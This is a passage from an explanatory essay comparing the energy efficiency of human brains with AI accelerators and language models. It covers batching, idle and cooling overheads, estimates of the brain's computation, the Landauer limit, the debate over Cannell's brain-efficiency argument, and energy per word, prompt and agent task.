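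Small batches also waste arithmetic. The A100's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed width, so when there are too few requests to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. When Karfakis and colleagues ran a small language model on small batches, they counted up to 64 times as many operations as necessary. Multiplying by zero takes about half as much energy as useful arithmetic, but in the worst case the padding still used a fifth of the chip's dynamic energy.

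People who run a language model on their own computer usually have a batch of one. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, measured 18 small models on a single consumer graphics card. The most efficient, with half a billion parameters, used 0.27 joules per token, and models with 7 billion used 2.4 to 2.5. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that loading 7 billion 16-bit parameters from LPDDR5, a kind of memory common in phones and laptops, would use 2.24 joules per token, however efficient the arithmetic. The measured and calculated figures for 7 billion parameters are close partly by chance, since the measured models used compressed parameters and a different kind of memory, but both are far above the 0.087 joules per token of the 64-person batch.

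Larger batches save so much energy that a chip can use less energy per token even if its memory uses more energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a large language model on the A100's HBM and on GDDR7, which uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit but offers more than three times the capacity. When each user needed more than 20 tokens a second, batches had to stay small and HBM produced 12 to 15 per cent more tokens per joule. Below that speed, GDDR7 had room for much larger batches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM.

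Vartziotis and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about data movement. In their model of a request with 500 input and 500 output tokens, arithmetic uses more energy than memory for most language models. Batching explains at least part of the difference. Their fit to measured energy use implies that a request fetches only a small fraction of the parameters from HBM, which makes sense if many requests share each fetch. They also count six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. That is the usual rule for training, but producing a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Correcting this would cut their estimate for arithmetic by two-thirds. Still, their result is a good reason not to apply the 220-fold ratio to a busy data centre. With a full batch, loading the parameters uses little energy per user, and most of the remaining memory traffic is the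 KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

A brain gets none of these savings because it cannot hold 64 unrelated conversations at once. It stays efficient while responding to one stream of events with little delay, which is the situation in which a chip is least efficient. Comparing a brain with a fully loaded chip therefore also means comparing one person thinking with a machine answering dozens of people, each of whom waits a little longer for the reply.

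### Idle chips, cooling and power conversion

Chips use energy even when idle. Zähl and colleagues found that their graphics card drew 12 to 26 watts while a model was loaded in its memory but not in use. For one of the 7-billion-parameter models, the idle draw was 20 watts and an average answer used 821 joules. Leaving the card idle for a day would therefore use about as much energy as 2,100 answers, so someone who asks 50 questions a day uses far more energy on idling than on answers. The card would draw some of that idle power even without a model loaded.

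Data centres keep their chips busier, but demand rises and falls through the day, and companies need enough chips for the peak. Data centres also use electricity to run the fans, pumps and chillers that remove heat, and they lose some in transformers and backup batteries before it reaches the servers. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity that a whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Vartziotis and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, that found an average of about 1.56, or 0.56 joules of overhead for every joule that reached the computing equipment. Many of the sites surveyed were not built for AI, so the average may not fit the newest AI data centres. PUE counts a server's own fans, power supplies and general-purpose processors as computing equipment,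 so the 0.56 doesn't include the energy they use on top of the accelerator's.

These overheads multiply. Suppose an accelerator draws 600 watts for the eight hours a day it is busy and 100 watts for the sixteen hours it is idle. It uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours answering requests and 1.6 while idle. At a PUE of 1.56, the site uses 10 kilowatt-hours in all, about twice the energy used to answer requests. The 0.087 joules per token in the 64-person batch would become 0.18.

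Anyone who counts these overheads for the machine has to decide whether to count the brain's too. Blood cools the brain and brings it fuel, but the brain's 20 watts do not include the energy used by the heart, lungs and gut that make this possible. Counting all 100 watts used by the resting body would give the brain the equivalent of a PUE of about 5, which overstates its overhead because the body does much besides supporting the brain.

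## Operations per joule and the physical limit

Batching, idle time and cooling all change how much energy a chip uses per answer. A narrower comparison is the energy used per operation. For a chip, this is the power it draws in watts divided by the number of operations it does per second. The same calculation for a brain depends on what counts as an operation, and published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

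### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Coefficient Giving's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). He asked how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

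That is not the same as counting what the brain does, because neurons don't work in FLOPs. Carlsmith compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and estimating how many bricks would make a bridge that does the same job. The estimate can show that a certain number of bricks is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His four methods gave these ranges:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
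|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | An image classifier, for the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | A supercomputer benchmark | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | Comparison with one GPU | 10¹⁴ or less |
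| Limit | The least energy needed to erase a bit | A ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

The mechanistic method counts the signals that neurons exchange. Carlsmith assumes that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ in total. The simplest model needs one FLOP per spike received, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to cover more detailed models of synapses and some models of learning, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when neurons fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, depending on the model, which adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

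The functional method estimates the computation needed to roughly reproduce the work of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, as a detector of edges and motion. It has about a million output fibres. He assumed that each fibre signals ten detections a second and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which gives 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, so scaling up from them gives a much higher figure for the brain.

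Carlsmith based his estimate for the visual cortex on a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guessed that 0.003 to 1 per cent of the brain does this job, and that the program would need 10 to 1,000 times as much computing to see as well as a person. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

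The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow links through a large network, and treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second, and AI Impacts applied this ratio to the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, judged from a rougher comparison that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, a 2017 Nvidia GPU. Carlsmith checked neither estimate in detail.

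He puts most weight on the mechanistic range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. For these figures, he assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can read it fast enough. No single accelerator comes close to meeting these conditions for a network the size of a brain.

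### Reasons for a higher or lower figure

The mechanistic count includes operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons need even finer timing. Cells in an owl's hearing system, for example, respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in a sound's arrival time.

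The largest upward revision comes from treating a single neuron as a complicated device. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of one cortical neuron from the spikes arriving at its synapses. A good imitation took a network of five to eight layers, whereas the standard artificial neuron is a single unit that adds up its inputs. Much of the difference comes from the dendrites, which combine signals in complicated ways before passing them to the cell body. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith notes that this result could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, since each imitation needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and there are about 10¹¹ neurons.

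That figure probably overstates what a computer would need. Beniaguev and colleagues built a network to imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron. Its size shows how hard the neuron's behaviour is to copy, which may have little to do with how much of that behaviour matters for thinking. Carlsmith draws a parallel with the V100, a GPU with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually does about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times less.

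Matching the brain may take fewer operations than its neuron count implies. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, so a program might track ten quantities instead of thousands of cells. Some of this redundancy may exist because single neurons are unreliable, a problem that digital chips don't have. Leaving out whole regions would save less. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have only mild intellectual impairments. But it has only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy, and some skills probably depend on it.

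Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, but adds that it is generally easier to show that a certain amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### Counting operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp makes a simpler estimate, which counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation:

1. The average neuron fires about 0.7 times a second, so each synapse receives about 0.7 spikes a second.
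2. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 7 × 10¹³ operations a second. With 10¹⁵, it makes 7 × 10¹⁴.
3. Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion operations per joule.

Each operation therefore uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules. This range includes all the energy the brain uses, even for maintenance. Lennie's figure of a little over 0.01 picojoules for each synapse that responds is lower, as expected, because it covers only the receiving side. Counting only the 6 to 10 watts that reach the brain's working parts would double or triple the number of operations per joule.

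A chip's closest equivalent to a synaptic event is a multiply-accumulate, which also combines one input with one stored strength. Its energy use depends heavily on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each value, because lower precision needs smaller circuits and moves less data. Synapses in rat brains hold about 4.7 bits each, so 4-bit arithmetic is the nearest match.

In Olin-Ammentorp's survey of 170 accelerators, most did fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or exceeded that figure. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives figures for newer chips in FLOPs. Because a multiply-accumulate is two FLOPs, the last column of this table halves them:

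| System | Precision | Trillion FLOPs per joule | Trillion multiply-accumulates per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, sustained | 64 bits | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), peak | 16 bits | 4 | 2 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), peak in training | 4 bits | 18 | 9 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), peak in inference | 4 bits | 25 | 12.5 |
| AI hardware in real use, Sharma's estimate | 16 bits or fewer | 1 | 0.5 |
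| Human brain, from Olin-Ammentorp | about 4.7 bits | – | 3.5 to 35 |

At its peak, Rubin falls within the brain's range of operations per joule. But the peak figures are the manufacturer's best case, and they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Sharma's figure for real use accounts for data movement, cooling and idle time, and at that rate the brain does 7 to 70 times as many operations per joule as the chip. A synapse also does more than a multiply-accumulate, because it stores its own strength and can change it with experience.

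Sharma's own range for the brain is far higher, at 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. He gets it by dividing published estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second by 20 watts. The top of his range is about 1,400 times the bottom of Olin-Ammentorp's.

Mead's 1990 estimate is higher still, at 10,000 trillion operations per joule, about 2,900 times Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure. Mead's total of 10¹⁶ operations a second is about 140 times Olin-Ammentorp's lower count, and he in effect divided it by 1 watt instead of 20. The two estimates do not conflict on how neurons work.

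Estimates based on simulation differ even more, because they depend on how much detail the simulation includes. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the model represented groups of neurons and 10⁴³ if it represented single molecules. By the second standard, any physical object would look like an extremely efficient computer, since simulating every molecule in a cup of tea would also take an enormous number of FLOPs.

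The count of spikes arriving at synapses is the most useful of these measures for comparing brains with AI chips. By this count, the brain performs between several and about a hundred times as many operations per joule as hardware in ordinary use, depending mainly on how many synapses a brain has. This does not show whether a brain gets more thinking done per joule, because a program might need many more or many fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

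### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in. A stored bit could be 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever its previous value, leaves one possibility instead of two, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

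By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. Adding an amount of heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

The brain is at about 310 kelvin (37 degrees Celsius), so erasing one bit there releases at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, and the 6 to 10 watts that reach the brain's working parts would be enough for 2 to 3 × 10²¹.

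A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. That allows at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such additions a second on 20 watts. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient existing designs for multiplying two n-bit numbers erase 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second.

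These limits also cast doubt on treating Beniaguev and colleagues' result as a count of the brain's own operations. If the brain did 10²¹ FLOPs a second, it would have enough energy for only about 7 bit erasures per FLOP, fewer than the minimum for 8-bit arithmetic. Either the brain computes in a way that hardly resembles arithmetic or, more likely, most of those FLOPs are needed only because a digital network is imitating a living cell.

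Landauer's limit doesn't apply to computation that erases nothing. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching a brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, because the brain's parts release far more heat than the minimum. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, some 36 times the Landauer limit, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, his estimate would imply at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

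David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, went further in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). He expected estimates based on Landauer's principle to be far too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Other biological machinery is much more efficient. Ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit.

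By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, each spike arriving at a synapse uses 10⁷ to 10⁸ times the energy needed to erase one bit. If the spike does one bit's worth of work, the brain is extremely wasteful. Whether it does is the main question in a long online argument among AI researchers and hobbyists.

### The case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size. He was disputing AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving a millionfold after it matched the brain, perhaps quickly if AI systems did the designing. If Cannell is right, most of the possible improvement will have happened by then.

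His argument has three main steps:

1. **Reliable bits take more than the minimum energy.** Heat jostles every physical part, so a switch that uses only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature, is wrong about half the time. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 0.1 eV the switch is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. Dependable computing therefore takes about 50 times the minimum.
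2. **Wires use energy along their whole length.** Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny switches, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, that pass a bit along. At 1 eV each, sending a bit one millimetre takes around 0.1 picojoules. Applied to all the brain's axons and dendrites, each carrying about 10 bits a second, this gives about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable.
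3. **Synapses multiply with analog quantities.** An analog device represents a number by an amount of something, such as electric charge, and random variation blurs the amount. More precision requires more charged particles. Cannell calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them and roughly 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt.

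The last two steps add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain actually uses about 10 watts, which would be 5 to 50 times the minimum. He also says that GPUs of 2021 were only 10 to 100 times above their practical limit, which would leave little room for conventional chips to become much more energy-efficient than brains.

Cannell's estimate for wires agrees well with real hardware. *RPU* puts the energy of sending a bit one millimetre inside a memory chip at 0.2 picojoules, twice his figure. This supports his model as a description of current wires, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of wire that use less energy.

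### Replies and counter-replies

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three steps. On reliability, it points out that a switch may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely but needn't lose that energy as heat. In principle, a circuit can recover most of it and release only the Landauer minimum, however reliable the bit. Cannell replied that only reversible computers, which hardly exist, recover that energy, and that conventional chips and brains turn all of it into heat. The objection is physically correct, so Cannell's step holds only for conventional machines.

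The disagreement about wires is similar. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, and the reply gives the example of a hard drive full of data drifting through space, which can carry its bits any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that light can carry signals with little loss, but argues that its wavelength is about 1,000 times too long for the short connections that fill a chip, and that superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, are impractical. The reply says that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A limit based on which wires people can build relies on a forecast about engineering, so it is weaker than a limit set by thermodynamics.

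The third objection is that a computer does not have to multiply with analog quantities. Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in theory take less than 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV. Cannell answered that this ignores the energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires inside the multiplier.

Figures from Carlsmith's report and Cannell's post allow a rough check. An ordinary 8-bit digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors. If each one uses 1 eV to switch and drives ten of Cannell's minimal wire segments at 1 eV each, the total is 33,000 eV, five times his analog figure. If the wires used no energy and each of the 512 erasures took only the Landauer minimum, the total would be about 9 eV. Whether digital multiplication uses far less energy than a synapse or more therefore depends almost entirely on the wires and switches.

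Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", since the unqualified claim sounds much stronger. He also said he had never meant to rule out reversible or quantum computers in the distant future, only to answer a scenario in which AI improves itself rapidly on ordinary chips.

The debate continued in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. One commenter asked how the brain could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit when each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of ions through membranes, all of which cells must pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse doesn't just pass on one bit but also stores a strength, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing this precisely takes many particles. The commenter replied that this didn't explain why a synapse needed 10,000 of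 them.

The number of particles needed depends on how precise a synapse has to be, and this is the weakest part of Cannell's argument. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of particles, so distinguishing ten times as many levels takes about 100 times as many particles. Eight bits, or 256 levels, takes about 65,000 particles, which is close to Cannell's figure. The 26 levels that Bartol and colleagues measured in rat synapses take about 700. At that precision, the minimum power for all the brain's synapses falls roughly a hundredfold, to between 0.001 and 0.01 watts.

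Cannell expects most synapses to be much less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones use most of the energy and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn. Unreliable synapses make his figure harder to defend. Lennie assumed that half of them fail to respond to any given spike, and a response that fails at random half the time can't carry 8 bits of precision from a single spike. A neuron can recover some precision by averaging over many spikes, but then each spike does less than one 8-bit multiplication.

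Levy and Calvert's estimate that the brain's computation uses about 10⁸ times the energy of an ideal device seems to contradict Cannell. Most of the gap may come from what each side counts. Levy and Calvert count one computation per spike, while Cannell counts a multiplication for each of the 2,000 or more synaptic transmissions that lead up to it. He also allows each multiplication about 300,000 times the Landauer minimum. These two differences multiply to more than 10⁸, so the two sides can agree on how much energy the brain uses but disagree on whether it is wasteful.

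Two lower estimates also give reason to doubt Cannell's minimum for synapses across the whole brain, which reaches 1 watt at the top of his range. Levy and Calvert put computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts, and Lennie's budget implies a figure under 0.4 watts. The cortex is only part of the brain, so these figures don't strictly conflict with Cannell's, but his minimum is probably too high because it may exceed the real energy use.

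### How far machines could surpass brains

Cannell's argument holds best for chips that use ordinary wires, throw away the energy in each bit and do roughly as many operations as a brain does. Sharma's figure for AI hardware in real use is about 0.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per joule. If conventional chips could still improve 10 to 100 times, as Cannell estimated for the GPUs of 2021, they would reach 5 to 50 trillion, almost exactly the brain's range. If anything, this overestimates the remaining improvement, since chips have already made some of it since 2021.

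Carlsmith's figures allow for more improvement. As of 2020, digital computers used about 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer minimum for every bit they erased, and engineers expected progress to level off between 10³ and 10⁵ times that minimum. The remaining improvement could therefore be anything from almost none to a thousandfold. This uncertainty about how far ordinary chips can improve is about as large as the brain's present lead over them.

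Without losses in wires, the gap could be much larger. A 20-watt computer at the Landauer limit, using the 512-erasure multiplier, could do about 10¹⁹ 8-bit multiplications a second. That is 20,000 to 200,000 times the brain's 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second. No known physical law rules out such a machine, but nobody knows how to build one.

Reversible computing could in theory go below the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information. A step is reversible if its output is enough to reconstruct its input. Adding 5 and 3 and keeping only the 8 is irreversible, since 8 could also have come from 6 and 2. Keeping the 8 and the 5 makes it reversible. To avoid filling its memory with intermediate results, a reversible computer can copy out the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns that memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This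 takes more time and memory, though Carlsmith's sources considered the overhead manageable.

The hardware is much harder, because each switch must also release almost no heat. As of 2020, a V100 used about 10⁹ times the Landauer minimum per FLOP. Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, has said that the precision needed would make today's best devices look as crude as carving on stone tablets. He considered the trade-off between speed and energy the biggest problem, because reversible circuits lose less heat when they run more slowly. Cannell adds that ordinary chips erase small errors at every step, while in a reversible machine errors build up and correcting them takes energy. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on the question doubted that the brain computes reversibly, because it is warm, noisy and built from large parts, and it sends chemical signals by diffusion, which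 is irreversible.

Even a firm limit on energy per operation would not set a minimum number of operations for a task. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a person a great many spikes but takes a chip one operation. Cannell believes that the brain's algorithms are also close to efficient, but he describes this part of his case as softer and less quantitative, and his energy calculations give it no support.

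A commenter in the prize thread pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities could draw 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts and its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost 2 dollars an hour. Cannell agreed that chips were scarcer than electricity, but said that energy matters far more for robots, and that the world's power production of under 5 terawatts (trillion watts) could run at most 250 million of these 20-kilowatt machines.

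Running faster also takes more power. Cannell estimates that a machine with the brain's efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million steps and 10 megawatts at a billion. The energy per step is the same in each case, so a machine no more efficient than a brain could think a thousand times faster, as long as its owner could supply the power and remove the heat.

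## Energy per word, per job and per lifetime of learning

People and language models now both produce sentences, answers and reports, so we can compare the energy they use per finished piece of work instead of per operation.

### Six joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp first estimates the brain's energy use per word from the speed of conversation. People talk at a median rate of about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, which gives a range from 12 joules per word at the slow end to 4 at the fast end.

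For the machines, he used public measurements of 12 language models running on data-centre accelerators and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people. His conversion probably overstates the models' energy use. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) assumes 0.75 words per token, or about 1.3 tokens per word, which would cut the models' energy per word by a third.

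The 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 described earlier gives a similar result. When 64 people share the chip, the model uses 0.18 joules per token, including idle time and cooling. At two tokens per word, that is 0.36 joules per word, a seventeenth of the brain's figure. With a single user, it uses 3.1 joules per word excluding idle time and cooling, about half the brain's figure. The 7-billion-parameter models that Zähl and colleagues ran on a home graphics card used about 5 joules per word, nearly as much as a brain.

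Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's whole 20 watts because a person can't switch off the parts that have nothing to do with talking. Counting only the extra energy used for concentrating, about 5 per cent of the total, would lower the brain's figure to 0.3 joules per word, slightly less than the shared chip uses.

Speech is also an easy way to produce words. Someone who spends seven hours writing a 1,000-word report uses about 500 joules of brain energy per word, mostly to work out what to write. Machines that do a lot of work before they answer also use most of their energy on that work, so energy per visible word is a poor measure for difficult tasks.

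### Why another comparison favours the brain a hundredfold

The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* says that a real-time conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a whole human brain, which would be at least 2,000 watts. It adds that this understates the brain's advantage, since only a small part of the brain handles the conversation.

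Both claims can be true, because Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word and The Transmitter compares power. The Transmitter also sets a whole group of GPUs, which normally serves many people, against one person's brain. To see how much these two choices matter, suppose that a 2,000-watt group of GPUs runs a large model at the speeds the H100 reached with the small one:

1. **Power.** The GPUs draw 2,000 watts and the brain 20, so the brain is ahead by a factor of 100.
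2. **Energy, with one user.** The GPUs write about 100 words a second, 30 times as fast as a person talks. They use 20 joules per word, so the brain's lead falls to about 3.
3. **Energy, with 64 users.** The GPUs write about 1,950 words a second in total and use 1 joule per word, a sixth of the brain's figure.

A large model may well produce fewer than 100 words a second, which would make the machine look worse in the second and third steps. But people listen much more slowly than that, so in a live conversation the model finishes its reply long before the person has taken it in, and the GPUs spend the rest of the time on other people's requests. The Transmitter's figure would fit a machine that only talked to one person, such as a robot with an onboard computer.

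Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer, which does not yet approximate human intelligence. Supercomputers split their power among many calculations, so this comparison, too, is a poor guide to the energy needed for any one of them.

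### Energy per prompt

Google published the most detailed measurement from a company that runs a chatbot. In August 2025 it reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 joules, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. That total includes 0.14 Wh for the accelerators, plus the energy used by the rest of the servers, idle machines and cooling.

Couch explains that Google found its median by working out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranking the models by that average, and reporting the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A few very long requests to a larger model would therefore not affect the median.

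Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* says this median fell 33-fold in 12 months. It must therefore have been about 8 Wh a year earlier, which is what a brain uses in 24 minutes. Some of the fall may have come from a smaller model now handling the median prompt, although Google says the quality of the answers rose.

Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to Google's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025 but did not explain how OpenAI measured it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, calculated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient data centres. They also found that well-known estimates based on less realistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high.

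Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them so that they all covered servers and cooling. The last column of this table converts his figures into the time a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy:

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 9 minutes |
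| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

A short chat answer is about 250 to 500 tokens. At 0.75 words per token, 0.34 Wh per answer comes to 3 to 7 joules per word. Commercial chatbots therefore use about as much energy per word as a person talking, and the large advantage in the 8-billion-parameter example applies to small models.

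Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Zähl and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in a model with 4 billion parameters raised its energy use from 879 to 3,590 joules per prompt. The energy per token hardly changed, but the model wrote about four times as many tokens.

The evidence for large reasoning models is weaker. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's 4.7 Wh come from one study, which inferred energy use from public data on speed and hardware. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) quotes 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. That is about 80 joules per output token, at least 16 times the rate for a short chat answer. The long input accounts for some of the difference, and the study's assumptions about how many users share each chip may also account for some.

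### Seven hours of office work

AI agents, models that work through a task on their own in many steps, use far more energy than chatbots. At every step, an agent sends its instructions, its earlier work and any new results back through the model. The model keeps most of this in its KV cache, but reading the cache still takes energy.

Couch, who works in software, used his own records to estimate the energy used in a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called the result "napkin math". His median session involved 24 requests to the model and 592,000 tokens, and by his estimate used 41 Wh. He started from a published estimate for GPT-4o and assumed that different kinds of token use energy in proportion to their price, so reading a cached token would take a tenth of the energy of processing a new one.

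In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe counted 1,138 prompts over eight weeks. These led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens, 96 per cent of them cache reads. He estimated 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh that depends mostly on the energy used by a cache read, which no AI company has published. Bahi's figure of 150 Wh for an agent task comes from Hausfather, so it is not independent confirmation of his estimate.

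A person's brain uses 140 Wh during seven hours of office work. In a short post on a personal blog, Anand compares people with AI agents on tasks like those in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work. He estimates that a person needs about 7 hours and 135 Wh per task and that an agent uses 50 to 500 Wh, so the agent could be anywhere from about three times more efficient to about three times less.

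The estimate of 50 to 500 Wh is a rough guess. Anand assumes 75,000 to 600,000 tokens per task and gives 500 Wh for the top of that range. Couch estimated 41 Wh, a twelfth as much, for almost the same number of tokens, because nearly all of his tokens were cache reads, which use little energy. Nobody can choose between the two estimates without knowing the mix of tokens.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured the energy use of agents running on a small local computer as they worked on a set of electrical engineering tasks. They used 42 to 102 Wh per attempt, with a median of 79. The computer drew 25 to 34 watts on average, a little more than a brain, so a typical attempt took two to three hours. An engineer who needed more than four hours for the same task would use more brain energy than the agent used in a typical attempt. These tasks are one narrow kind of work,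 though, and models that can run on a small computer are usually less capable than those in data centres.

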